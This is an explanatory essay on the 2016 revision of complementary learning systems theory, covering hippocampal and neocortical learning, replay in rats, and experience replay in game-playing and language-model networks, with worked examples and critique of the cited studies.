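# Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland's 2016 update of complementary learning systems theory

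## Why would an intelligent agent need two learning systems?

Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory concerns how mammals learn and remember. It holds that effective learning requires both a fast store of specific experiences in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and a slow learner of general structure in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. In July 2016, Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and James McClelland published a revision of the theory, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Kumaran and Hassabis worked at the AI company Google DeepMind and were also affiliated with University College London, and McClelland was a psychologist at Stanford University. They wanted to reconcile the theory with twenty years of new findings about the brain and connect it with the design of artificial agents.

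James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly first stated the theory in 1995, in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. It has roots in the work of the British theorist David Marr, who proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus is a "simple memory" that records the day's events and passes them to the neocortex, which sorts them into categories. Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015), in *Memory, modelling and Marr*, retrace his estimate of the memory's size. He assumed that events arrive at most once a second and are transferred overnight, so the hippocampus needs room for about 100,000 of them, roughly the number of seconds in a day. Marr also remarked that the neocortex would need an adequate sample of experience before it could sort anything. The 1995 paper develops that remark into a general argument that the neocortex has to learn slowly.

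The argument needs a few terms. A neural network is a set of simple units that pass activity to one another. A connection weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit drives another. Training nudges the weights after each example so as to shrink the error in the output, and the learning rate sets the size of the nudge. (Reinforcement learning, which enters with the artificial agents of the 2016 paper, means learning by trial and error which actions bring reward.)

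In CLS theory, the neocortex learns parametrically and the hippocampus works more like an instance-based memory. A parametric learner, such as a neural network, adjusts a shared set of weights and keeps no separate record of each experience. An instance-based memory stores individual experiences and compares new input with them to produce an answer. A simple version, the nearest-neighbour method, finds the stored examples most similar to the new input and uses their known outputs to predict the new one.

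### Why the parametric learner has to be slow

Each experience is only one sample of the world. Let a weight w estimate the average of some quantity x that varies from one experience to the next. After each experience the learner moves w part of the way towards the latest value:

w ← w + ε(x − w)

Here ε is the learning rate. At ε = 1 the weight just copies the last experience. At smaller values it is a running average, in which the experience n steps back counts with weight ε(1 − ε)^n. If the experiences are independent and each has variance σ², the variance V of the weight settles where one more update leaves it unchanged:

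V = (1 − ε)²V + ε²σ², so V = σ² · ε/(2 − ε)

The estimate still has a third of the variance of a single experience when ε = 0.5, but about 2.6% when ε = 0.05. The 1995 paper uses a rule of this form, in which x is the product of two units' activities, so the weight comes to measure how much the two are active together. Such signals can be very faint. McClelland and colleagues cite a case from Ralph Linsker's 1986 model of the visual system in which finding the right direction for a weight took about 8,000 input patterns.

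A learning rate that declines with experience works better than a fixed one. A learner that sets ε to 1/n at the nth experience always holds the exact mean of its experiences so far, and it learns quickly at first and slowly later. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the neocortex may do something similar, with larger changes in childhood. They also offer this as a speculative part of the reason why adults remember so little of their earliest years. On this account, the cortical code was changing quickly, so traces that the hippocampus stored under the old code became hard to read. But a declining rate doesn't allow fast learning late in life, because each new experience still has to count for little.

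The other reason for slowness is that the best change to one weight depends on all the others, which would be true even if the learner could see every experience at once. For example, suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by one weight and then by another. If both weights are 0.5, the output is 0.25. If the target is 1, raising either weight to 2 gives exactly the right answer, but raising both gives 4. Each correction is right only if the other weight doesn't change, so a network has to take small steps and recalculate the corrections after each one.

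Learning is also difficult at the start of training. If the second weight is close to zero, changing the first hardly affects the output, so the error gives little guidance about which way to move it. Kumaran and colleagues stress this problem for deep networks, which have many layers, because the signals stay weak and noisy until experience has shaped the weights somewhat. A network that learns example by example faces both problems, and McClelland and colleagues knew of no analysis of when each one dominates.

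### What a slow learner cannot do alone

Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that escapes from a lion at a watering hole. The animal should avoid the place after that one encounter. Suppose w is its estimate of the danger there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learning rate ε is 0.05. One encounter raises w from 0 to only 0.05, and it takes fourteen in a row to raise it above 0.5.

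A bigger step would let the animal learn more about the lion from so important an event, but it can also spoil the animal's knowledge of less threatening animals, because the same weights store everything else it knows. This loss of old knowledge when a network's weights change to fit new information is called catastrophic interference. McCloskey and Cohen named it in 1989, after trying a network on a standard memory test. In the test, people learn a list of arbitrary word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list with the same first words and new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People can still recall more than half of the first list when their learning of the second has levelled off. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

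Arbitrary word pairs have little structure to lose, though, so McClelland and colleagues turned to a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Given a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it has to activate every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". The team trained it for 500 sweeps through the facts at a learning rate of 0.1. After 25 sweeps its internal codes were still disordered, with oak closer to canary than to pine. After 200 the plants had separated from the animals, and after 500 the codes were also grouped into two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Because slow learning has organized its codes this way, such a network can learn that a sparrow is a bird and then answer other questions about sparrows correctly without training on them.

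McClelland and colleagues then taught the network about the penguin, a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one condition, the network saw only the penguin facts, up to 100 times in a row. In the other, called interleaved learning, the penguin facts were mixed in with the full set of training facts. The learning rate was the same in both. The network learned the penguin facts much faster when it saw them alone, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. McClelland and colleagues measured this interference as the average error over the 15 "can" questions in the original training set. Answers about fish improved slightly, since fish can do everything a penguin can, but answers about birds became much worse. With interleaving, the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin, but it could eventually learn the exception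 with very little interference.

The interference was milder here than with the word lists, and the penguin is a biased test case because it contradicts what the network knows about birds. One of the two 2016 amendments concerns new facts that fit existing knowledge, which *Integration of new information in memory* later studied with similar networks. Evidence from real brains was also thin in 1995. The 1995 paper relies on a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who had found that highly repetitive movement tasks blurred the relevant regions of sensory cortex and impaired control of the limb, and that mixed practice could reverse the damage.

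Several researchers had reduced interference within a single network, mostly by giving different items codes that overlap less. Robert French pointed out in 1991 that less overlap also means less generalization. A network applies what it learns about robins to sparrows because the two share units. CLS theory accepts this trade-off and divides learning between two systems. The neocortex has overlapping codes and changes in small steps, while the hippocampus has distinct codes and changes in large steps. Replay of hippocampal records lets the neocortex learn new events interleaved with old ones.

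### How the hippocampus stores an event

The fast system has to keep similar events distinct (pattern separation) and recover a whole event from a piece of it (pattern completion). Kumaran and colleagues trace both processes through the hippocampal circuit.

The entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus, receives activity from across the neocortex, some of it for the water and some for the lion, and holds a compressed description of the scene. In rodents, about 200,000 entorhinal cells project to about a million cells in the dentate gyrus. Inhibition there is strong enough that a cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together, so only about 0.5 to 1% of dentate cells respond to a given situation, compared with an estimated 7 to 10% in the entorhinal cortex. Each active dentate cell has very powerful "detonator" synapses on about 15 randomly placed cells in the next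 region, CA3, and these synapses select the CA3 cells that will represent the event.

The connections among those CA3 cells now strengthen, as do the direct connections to them from the entorhinal cortex and the connections from CA3 to the next region, CA1. Activity returns from CA1 to the entorhinal cortex and spreads back to the neocortex. This return path changes only slowly. If it shifted with every new memory, the neocortex could no longer reconstruct the older ones.

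If the animal sees the watering hole again, the entorhinal input can reach CA3 directly, without the dentate gyrus, where it activates some of the old pattern's cells. Their strengthened connections activate the rest. CA1 and the entorhinal cortex pass the result back to the neocortex, which recovers the memory of the lion along with the water.

A toy case in the 2016 paper shows how cells that respond to combinations make the patterns of activity for similar events overlap less. It has 5 input units and 10 output units, one for each possible pair of input units. The input patterns {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share 2 of their 3 active units, an overlap of 67%. Each pattern contains three pairs and so activates 3 output units, but only the unit for {2, 3} is common to both, which reduces the overlap to 33%. A smaller proportion of units is also active, 30% in the output compared with 60% in the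 input. If the output units detected triples instead, there would still be 10 of them, but each pattern would activate only one and the overlap would be zero.

CA3 itself seems to do some pattern completion and some pattern separation. In simulations, it pulls an input towards a stored pattern if the two are similar enough, and otherwise gives the input a new set of cells. Experiments support the dentate gyrus's role in separation. Animals with damage there have trouble learning to respond differently in two very similar environments but cope well with two dissimilar ones. Marr's model of the hippocampus could complete patterns but not separate them, as Willshaw and colleagues note, although he had used much the same method of separation in his model of the cerebellum.

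An agent that relied on the hippocampus for everything would be limited by its capacity. A deeper problem is that the hippocampus stores experiences in separate codes, which discard what those experiences have in common. An animal with only distinct records of robins and canaries would have little to go on when it met its first sparrow.

### The evidence from amnesia

In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, Henry Molaison, who had lost large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of the brain in an operation for epilepsy. He could hold information for a few minutes but formed no lasting memories of new events. He had also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, while his intellect and more distant memories seemed intact. Other patients with such damage keep their language, reading and general knowledge, and can still learn skills such as tracing a figure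 seen in a mirror if they practice over several sessions. This is roughly what we would expect if only a slow learning system remained. Patients are worse than healthy people at recalling the second word of a pair, but both groups do better when the two words already had a strong association, which suggests that both systems contribute to this kind of recall.

Hippocampal damage affects older memories less than recent ones, and in some severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more before it tapers off. McClelland and colleagues took this gradient as a sign of systems consolidation, the process by which a memory comes to be supported by the neocortex and no longer needs the hippocampus. Alternatively, the brain might store every memory twice at the outset, in a hippocampal form that fades quickly and a cortical form that fades slowly, with no transfer between them. In that case, an animal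 without a hippocampus should always do worse on older material, since its cortical traces have had longer to fade.

Experiments on animals found the opposite. Kim and Fanselow (1992) gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock and removed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats operated on after one day showed hardly any fear of the place where they had been shocked, and fear increased with the delay. Zola-Morgan and Squire (1990) trained monkeys on 100 pairs of objects before surgery. Afterwards, the monkeys scored a little over 60% on pairs learned about a week before the operation and about 70% on pairs learned 11 weeks before, compared with 50% for guessing. The rat result is clear, but the monkey data are noisy, and McClelland and colleagues call their evidence for consolidation "somewhat weak".

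They also put the process into equations. The hippocampal trace decays as S_h(t) = S_h(0)e^(−D_h·t). Per unit of time, the neocortical trace S_c gains C·S_h·(1 − S_c), as replay of the hippocampal trace trains the neocortex, and loses D_c·S_c. The fitted decay rate D_h was 0.25 a day (a half-life of about three days) for rats that had learned a food preference from another rat, 0.05 (about two weeks) for the frightened rats, and 0.001 (nearly two years) for people's memory of television shows. With five free parameters and a handful of data points per experiment, a good fit is a weak test, but it does show that one mechanism could cover very different time scales.

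Multiple trace theory explains the gradient without any transfer. Lynn Nadel, who had helped first formulate the CLS ideas, proposed it with Moscovitch in 1997. As *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes it, each retrieval encodes the memory in the hippocampus again, so one memory acquires several traces. An old memory that someone has recalled many times would have many traces, and partial damage would probably leave some of them intact. The two theories predict different results for complete hippocampal damage. If detailed memories always need the hippocampus, complete damage should erase them whatever their age, whereas on the 1995 account the oldest could survive. The 1995 paper itself notes that amnesia reaches further back when the damage is more extensive, which fits multiple trace theory at least as well. The rat experiments do not settle the question, because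 freezing in a cage may require only a general sense that the place is bad.

Kumaran and colleagues accept evidence that memory for the specific details of an event can depend on the hippocampal region for as long as the details last. This is compatible with the 1995 theory, in which the idiosyncratic parts of an episode often fade from the hippocampus before the neocortex has learned them, so the memory that survives is schematic. The 2016 paper also cites a water-maze study in which rats' behaviour at first reflected individual episodes, but 28 days after learning fitted a parametric summary. However, the 1995 paper also held that even arbitrary details can become independent of the hippocampus if they are reinstated often enough, which multiple trace theory denies.

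The 2016 paper lists what happens to hippocampal traces after consolidation as an open question. If the traces fade, something else must explain why some old memories are still rich in detail. If they persist, the dispute is largely about how much detail the neocortex ever comes to store.

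## What does replay do in brains and in game-playing networks?

Replay is the brain's reactivation of activity patterns from earlier experience during rest, sleep or pauses. CLS theory relies on it to mix new events with old ones as the neocortex learns. Kumaran and colleagues leave open where the old experiences come from. The hippocampus might replay all the recent events it still holds, or only those related to the new one. Either way, it could not protect knowledge whose hippocampal records faded long ago. Alternatively, the neocortex itself might generate activity that fits the knowledge it already stores, in which case the brain would not need the original records.

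### Evidence from resting rats

Most of the evidence for replay in brains comes from electrodes in the hippocampus of rats. Place cells there fire when the rat is at a particular location, so they fire in sequence as it runs along a track. When the rat pauses or sleeps, the hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of synchronous firing that last roughly a tenth of a second. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored also fired together in the sleep that followed, especially during ripples, but not in the sleep beforehand.

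Later experiments detected replay of whole sequences. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) report in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* that a replayed run usually takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, about 20 times faster than the real one. At that speed, cells that fired seconds apart during the run fire close enough together for the connections between them to strengthen, and the sequence can be repeated many times in a single sleep.

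For the theory to hold, the replayed activity must also reach the neocortex. In 2007, Ji and Wilson recorded from the hippocampus and visual cortex together and found that the two tended to replay similar runs at the same time. They could not tell which region started the replay, and the visual cortex sometimes replayed a run without detectable replay in the hippocampus. The order is clearer in the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, which receive the hippocampus's output and replay runs about 10 milliseconds after it does.

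Several research groups have disrupted ripples to test whether they matter for memory. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010) trained rats every day on two identical navigation tasks, with an hour's rest after each. During the rest after one of the tasks, they stimulated the fibres leading into the hippocampus to disrupt its activity around ripples. The rats learned that task significantly more slowly than the other, although the stimulation did not change their pattern of sleep and waking. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) compared separate groups of rats learning where to find food in an eight-armed maze. Rats whose ripples they disrupted during sleep learned more slowly and did consistently worse than rats stimulated outside ripples.

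Kumaran and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that replay contributes causally to systems consolidation, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry point out that stimulation during a ripple might damage memories in the hippocampus, or that replay might only stabilize memories there. Either would explain the slower learning even if replay transferred nothing to the neocortex. A better test would keep replay from reaching the neocortex and then check whether the memory still needs the hippocampus.

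An experiment by Maingret and colleagues comes closer, because it intervened in the neocortex. They gave rats too little time to learn where two objects stood, then stimulated the prefrontal cortex whenever a ripple occurred during sleep. The stimulation set off the cortical waves that often accompany ripples, and the rats still remembered the locations.

Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without ripples. They suggest that ripples tag a subset of replays connected with learning or novelty, so disrupting ripples leaves some replay intact. The timing of the disruption also seems to matter. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, report that interrupting ripples in waking rats had no effect on memory. But in *Prioritized experience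 replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, the same kind of interruption after a reward had moved made rats' routes less stable from one trial to the next, while stimulation delayed by 250 milliseconds did not. The evidence that ripples matter is stronger for rest after learning. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), disrupting ripples during that rest impaired four rats' fast learning of new food locations.

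### Replay of things that never happened

Replay often runs backwards and can contain routes that the animal never took, so it is not simply a recording of what the animal did. Gupta and colleagues studied rats that always ran from the central arm of a maze into the left or the right arm. Some replays went straight from the left arm to the right.

In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), Ólafsdóttir, Barry, Hassabis and colleagues looked for replay of a place that rats had seen but not visited. Four rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of the two arms. The experimenters put food in one arm, let the rats rest, and then opened the barrier to learn which cells fired where. During the rest, 7.37% of the bursts tested against the food arm matched the order in which cells later fired there,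 compared with 4.86% expected by chance. For the other arm, 4.41% matched, compared with 4.22% expected by chance. Although the effect is small in absolute terms (120 bursts out of 1,628), all four animals showed it. Researchers still dispute whether such "preplay" is real or comes from the statistics used to detect it.

Reward also affects replay of places that rats know well. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) describes experiments in which ripples were more frequent at rewarded sites and larger rewards increased backward replays but not forward ones. Danger can affect replay too. In an experiment similar to the lion example, Wu and colleagues gave rats mild shocks at one end of a track. Afterwards, the rats turned back before reaching that end, and just before they turned, their place cells replayed the path into the shock zone. Here replay seems to help the animal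 decide what to do next, a different function from teaching the neocortex.

Replay may depart from recent experience for reasons other than importance. Rats that have just run only one arm of a maze may replay the other arm while they eat. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, a modelling paper from 2026, explains this as ordinary recall, in which the present context brings back whatever the animal has associated with it.

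### Should rare events count for more?

The 1995 theory already allowed for the hippocampus to store important events preferentially. The 2016 paper adds that the hippocampus also replays them preferentially, so that the neocortex is "not a slave to the statistics of its environment". The paper's example is a child who has learned from many encounters that dogs are friendly and then meets an aggressive one. If the hippocampus replayed every encounter equally often, the many friendly dogs would outweigh the aggressive one. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus marks the frightening encounter and replays it more often, so that it changes what the child knows about dogs in general.

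The running average from the previous section shows how strong this effect could be. Let w be the child's estimate of how likely a dog is to attack, and let each replay move it towards 1 for an aggressive dog and 0 for a friendly one. w then settles near the aggressive dogs' share of the replays. If one dog in a hundred was aggressive and the hippocampus replays all of them equally often, w settles around 0.01. If the aggressive dog takes up a tenth of the replays, w settles around 0.1, even though the proportion of aggressive dogs is still one in a hundred.

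Kumaran and colleagues argue that the distortion is justified because memory is limited, an animal explores only part of its world, and memory serves the animal's goals. Too much caution means the child misses some pleasant encounters with dogs, while too little could mean a bite. But reweighting mixes how often dogs attack with how bad an attack would be, and an agent could instead estimate the frequency accurately and take the severity into account separately.

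One of the paper's open questions is when reweighting leads to a biased model of the world. The answer must depend partly on whether the neocortex can tell the cases apart. If the aggressive dog growled, extra replay may mostly teach the child that growling dogs are dangerous, with little effect on its opinion of other dogs. If nothing distinguished the aggressive dog, extra replay makes all dogs seem more dangerous. The paper also suggests, without direct evidence, that in post-traumatic stress disorder one terrible experience might come to dominate memory through "a runaway process of repeated reactivation".

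Surprise, novelty and reward trigger the release of chemicals such as dopamine in the hippocampus, and these chemicals could plausibly do the marking. Pfeiffer cites an experiment in which activating the dopamine inputs to the hippocampus made replay of a recently explored environment more likely. Later events may also raise the priority of an earlier one if they show that it mattered.

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar predict nearly the opposite in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (2024). In their model, the neocortex should store what has proved reliable, so replay should favour events the animal meets often over those it met once. They cite a study in which hippocampal connections that responded to cues at a fixed place took part in ripples more readily than those that responded to cues at random places. Replay could favour both rewarded and repeated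 events, since reward can make an event important and repetition can make it trustworthy. But these tendencies conflict in the case of the aggressive dog, and the rat experiments on reward do not resolve that conflict.

### The Deep Q-Network

Experience replay is a machine learning method that stores an agent's experiences and trains the agent on samples of them. Kumaran and colleagues' main example is the Deep Q-Network, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. An early version, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), beat all previous methods on six games and a human expert on three. DeepMind tested the 2015 version on 49 games, in a paper that Kumaran and Hassabis co-wrote.

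The network receives the last four screen images and computes an action value, Q(s, a), for every possible move. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after making move a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually makes the move with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It then stores the situation, the move, the reward r and the next situation s′ in a buffer that holds the latest million steps.

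To learn, the agent draws 32 steps at random from the buffer. For each, it compares the value of the move it made with a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The second term is the value of the best move in the next situation, discounted slightly by γ, which is set to 0.99. Suppose the network values a move at 4, the reward is 1 and the best next move is valued at 5. The target is then 5.95 and the prediction error 1.95, and training adjusts the weights to shrink that error. The program computes the values in the target with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 10,000 updates, so that the target doesn't move with each update.

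An agent that learned only from its latest steps would learn poorly, because successive screens are almost identical. Thirty-two of them contain little more information than one, and they all push the weights in the same direction. The agent's behaviour also determines the data it collects. If it starts moving left more often, it will mostly gather experience from the left side of the screen, which can reinforce a bad habit. Sampling at random from a large buffer reduces both problems and lets the agent learn from each step many times.

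DeepMind measured the contribution of experience replay on five games, with shorter training than in the main tests. It also removed the older copy of the network, alone and together with experience replay. These are the best average scores:

| Game | Complete system | No older copy | No experience replay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
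| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Kumaran and colleagues write that without experience replay, performance fell to at best about 30% of its former level. That figure is somewhat low. When only replay was removed, the network kept 3% of its score on Breakout, 14% on Enduro, 34% on Space Invaders, 35% on Seaquest and 39% on River Raid. When the older copy was removed too, the most it kept on any game was 28%, on Space Invaders. Removing replay alone still caused a severe loss on every game, although on Seaquest removing the older copy caused a larger one.

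The comparison with the brain is also limited because DeepMind trained a new network for each game. Experience replay protected what a network had learned in one part of a game while it played another, but no network had to remember Breakout while it learned Seaquest. Replay also sampled experiences uniformly, so it had no counterpart to the reweighting of important events.

### Prioritized experience replay

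Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind introduced such a counterpart in 2015. Their method gives each stored step i a priority p_i, based on the size of its last prediction error, and draws it with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

When α = 0, the agent is equally likely to draw any step, and with a larger α it draws surprising steps more often. Suppose α is 0.6 and the buffer holds 99 steps with an error of 0.1 and one with an error of 2. Each low-error step adds 0.1^0.6 ≈ 0.251 to the sum, and the high-error step adds 2^0.6 ≈ 1.516. The agent therefore draws the high-error step about 5.7% of the time, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. The method beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 games.

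Kumaran and colleagues say that this "resonates with" reweighting by the hippocampus. They do not mention that the method also contains a correction. When the agent trains on a step, it multiplies the change by a weight:

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

With N = 100 stored steps and β = 1, the weight of the rare step is 1/(100 × 0.057), or about 0.17. The agent draws the step nearly six times as often but learns only about a sixth as much each time, so the step's average influence returns to 1%. The network still benefits from training on the rare step more often and in smaller updates, but the weights cancel the change in statistics, and in the brain theory that change is the whole purpose of reweighting.

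Schaul and colleagues gradually raised β over training, from 0.4 to 1 in the version of the method described here. At a β of 0.4, the rare step would have about 2.9% of the total influence. The parallel with the 2016 proposal is therefore closest early in training and disappears by the end. A step's priority also falls as the network learns to predict it, which works against the kind of runaway loop that Kumaran and colleagues worry may occur in post-traumatic stress.

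### Did the theory inspire the method?

Kumaran and colleagues write that recent machine learning research "has drawn inspiration from CLS theory" and give the Deep Q-Network as the example. But Long-Ji Lin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had described experience replay in 1992, three years before the first CLS paper and two before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings. Lin, who worked with simulated robots, argued mainly that experience takes time and effort to gather, so an agent that uses each piece only once is wasting it.

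*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits experience replay to Lin. By 2015 the DeepMind team was calling it biologically inspired and citing the 1995 CLS paper alongside Lin's work. The method came from robotics, but CLS theory may well have encouraged the team, which included memory researchers, to try it in a deep network.

### Surprise-based replay in language models

In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping surprising examples helps a network that has to learn one task after another. They trained T5, an older Google language model, on a sequence of 15 language tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. Their method scores each example by how improbable its words are, on average, according to the model, and keeps the most surprising ones from each task. The buffer held 2% of the data, and the model trained on one old example for every two new ones.

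After the last task, a model trained with no protection against forgetting had an accuracy of 7.4% across all 15 tasks. A buffer of randomly chosen examples raised this to 69.1%, and a buffer of surprising ones to 72.1%. Training on all the tasks at once, the usual upper bound, gave 76.3%.

Hazard and colleagues also added a second set of weights that follows the first slowly:

θ_slow ← β · θ_slow + (1 − β) · θ_fast

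This is the running average from the previous section, with a learning rate of 1 − β. At β = 0.995 it averages over roughly the last 200 steps. At the end, the model answers questions using only the slow weights, and the surprise method reached 75.1% this way. Hazard and colleagues compare this to CLS theory, although here the buffer holds the separate records and both sets of weights are parametric learners.

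Choosing examples by surprise seems to have helped less than giving every task an equal share of the buffer and updating it only after each task. In the main comparison, the random buffer sampled the stream of examples as it arrived, while the surprise buffer gave every task an equal share. Hazard and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, in which both buffers had equal shares and took in new examples only after each task. With 300 stored examples, random choice scored 73.4% and surprise 74.2%, or 74.8% and 76.1% with the slow weights. With 150 examples, random choice was slightly ahead. With 1,500, surprise led by about 1.5 points without the slow weights and 2 with them. Hazard and colleagues also claim a lead of 2.48 points for the slow version when old examples are rarest, at one for every sixteen new ones, but the scores they report, 69.42% and 68.34%, differ by only 1.08 points.

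Two earlier studies had found that surprise was a poor way to choose what to store. The biological argument for using surprise is also weaker than Hazard and colleagues suggest. They cite Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's model as evidence that surprise drives replay, but that model predicts more replay of familiar events.

In one variant, Hazard and colleagues scored only the surprise of the correct answer and ignored the rest of the text. Accuracy fell to 61.2%, well below that of random selection. The researchers think the buffer filled up with a few surprising categories and never stored others. If so, the model was learning from a memory that no longer resembled the world, a problem Kumaran and colleagues had raised for the brain.

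## Can the hippocampus generalize, and can the neocortex learn fast?

The 1995 theory assigned separate records of events to the hippocampus and generalization to the neocortex, which had to learn slowly. By 2016, experiments had challenged both halves of this division. Within a single session, people could combine what they had learned on separate occasions, and the hippocampus was involved. Rats could learn something in one trial and no longer need the hippocampus to remember it two days later. Kumaran and colleagues use network models to answer both challenges, keeping the two systems but making the division of labour between them less strict.

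### Linking separate memories

In the paired associate inference task, people study pairs of objects, such as AB and BC, on separate trials. They then see A and have to choose between C and an object from another set. A and C have never appeared together, so their only link is their shared partner B. People can do this during or shortly after the session, which is too soon for slow, interleaved learning in the neocortex.

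Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review the evidence that the hippocampus matters for this kind of inference. Rats with hippocampal lesions fail at it, and people with damage in and around the hippocampus also do badly. Both typically still remember the original pairs. This is hard to explain if the hippocampus contributes only the records of AB and BC, because losing those records should also harm memory for the pairs, unless other regions have learned them by then.

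The brain might merge the memories during learning. Seeing BC would bring AB to mind, and the hippocampus would store a code that combines all three objects, so the link between A and C would exist before the test. Alternatively, the hippocampus might store AB and BC separately and combine them only when the test requires it.

In 2012, Kumaran and McClelland published REMERGE, a model of how the hippocampus combines separate memories at retrieval. It has two layers of units. Each unit in the feature layer, which corresponds roughly to the entorhinal cortex, stands for one object. Each unit in the conjunctive layer, which corresponds to the hippocampus proper, stands for a pair of objects that occurred together. A pair unit and the units for its two objects excite each other, while the pair units inhibit one another.

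Suppose the test shows A and C. A activates the pair unit AB, and C activates the pair unit BC. Both pair units send activity back to the feature layer, where they activate B, although B is not on the screen. B then further excites AB and BC, which suppress other pairs that involve A or C. The activity circulates until the network settles into a stable state that links A with C, with A, B, C, AB and BC all active.

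A wrong answer gets less support. If Z comes from another set, in which people studied XY and YZ, then a test showing A and Z activates B through AB and Y through YZ. If each link counts as 1 and we ignore inhibition, B receives 2 units of activity when A appears with C, whereas B and Y receive 1 each when A appears with Z. Because the pair units compete, activity that converges on one object has the advantage.

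An ordinary instance-based memory would compare A with its records only once and retrieve AB. REMERGE feeds the result back in as a new input, so it can also link items across longer chains, such as B to E after people have studied BC, CD and DE. The model may also explain how memories too weak for good recognition of single items can still support nearly normal generalization, since many weak traces can contribute to one judgement.

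Some recordings seem to support merged codes. Some neurons in the human hippocampus respond to any picture of a particular famous person, and even to the person's name. Kumaran and colleagues reply that responses vary by region. In one study, neurons in CA3 and the dentate gyrus tended to distinguish between pictures of the same person, while those in the entorhinal cortex and a neighbouring area responded more uniformly. The study sampled few neurons in CA1, which matters for the rival theory described below.

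The behavioural evidence is also mixed. *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* describes four experiments in which people who could link A with C had surprisingly poor memory for the episodes themselves, with near-chance memory for the source of the BC pairs. We might expect this if merging had blurred the episodes. But people who remembered the BC episodes better were also better at the inference, which makes more sense if they were drawing on separate records.

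Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the evidence was not enough to choose between the two explanations, and that both mechanisms may operate under different conditions. Their account also makes the two mechanisms hard to separate. If the hippocampus reactivates AB and BC together during rest, it could store the combination as a new memory, and the next inference would use this merged code.

### A second division of labour, inside the hippocampus

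Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed a rival model, C-HORSE, in 2017. It assigns single episodes to the usual route from the entorhinal cortex through the dentate gyrus and CA3 to CA1, and regularities across episodes to a direct route from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. Earlier models in the same family trained the direct connections in advance and then froze them, so CA1 only translated between codes. In C-HORSE, these connections change during the task. They use overlapping codes and learn more slowly than the connections in CA3 but faster than those in the neocortex. The model's hippocampus therefore contains a small version of the CLS division, and its direct route can pick up regularities within minutes or hours.

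In the inference task, the direct route gradually gives A and C overlapping codes, because both occur with B. This works only if AB and BC trials are interleaved. If all the AB trials came first, learning BC would interfere with what was learned from them, just as new facts interfere with old ones in the neocortex. REMERGE does not require interleaving, and neither does a merged code that forms when BC brings AB to mind. Singh and Schapiro cite behavioural experiments in which signs of merged memories appeared only after interleaved study. These experiments are the best evidence for C-HORSE on inference itself, because brain scans cannot easily distinguish the spread of activity in REMERGE from a merged code.

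Evidence for the two routes comes mostly from other tasks. Nakashiba and colleagues blocked the connection from CA3 to CA1 in mice. These mice were worse than normal mice at learning in a single trial that a place was dangerous, but over several days they learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool just as quickly. In another mouse experiment, shutting down CA1 slowed gradual learning from recent rewards, while shutting down CA3 or the dentate gyrus did not. Scans of people who had done the inference task also showed that the codes for A and C became more alike in CA1 and less alike in CA3 and the dentate gyrus.

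A patient with damage specific to the dentate gyrus succeeded at statistical learning, in which people watch or listen to a stream of items and pick up which ones tend to follow each other. In two other studies, amnesic patients with broader damage performed at or near chance on such tasks. These results suggest that a part of the hippocampus other than the dentate gyrus learns the regularities. But the first result comes from a single patient, and the task did not involve linking AB with BC. The amnesic patients also took their tests after the stream had ended, so they may have learned the regularities and then forgotten them.

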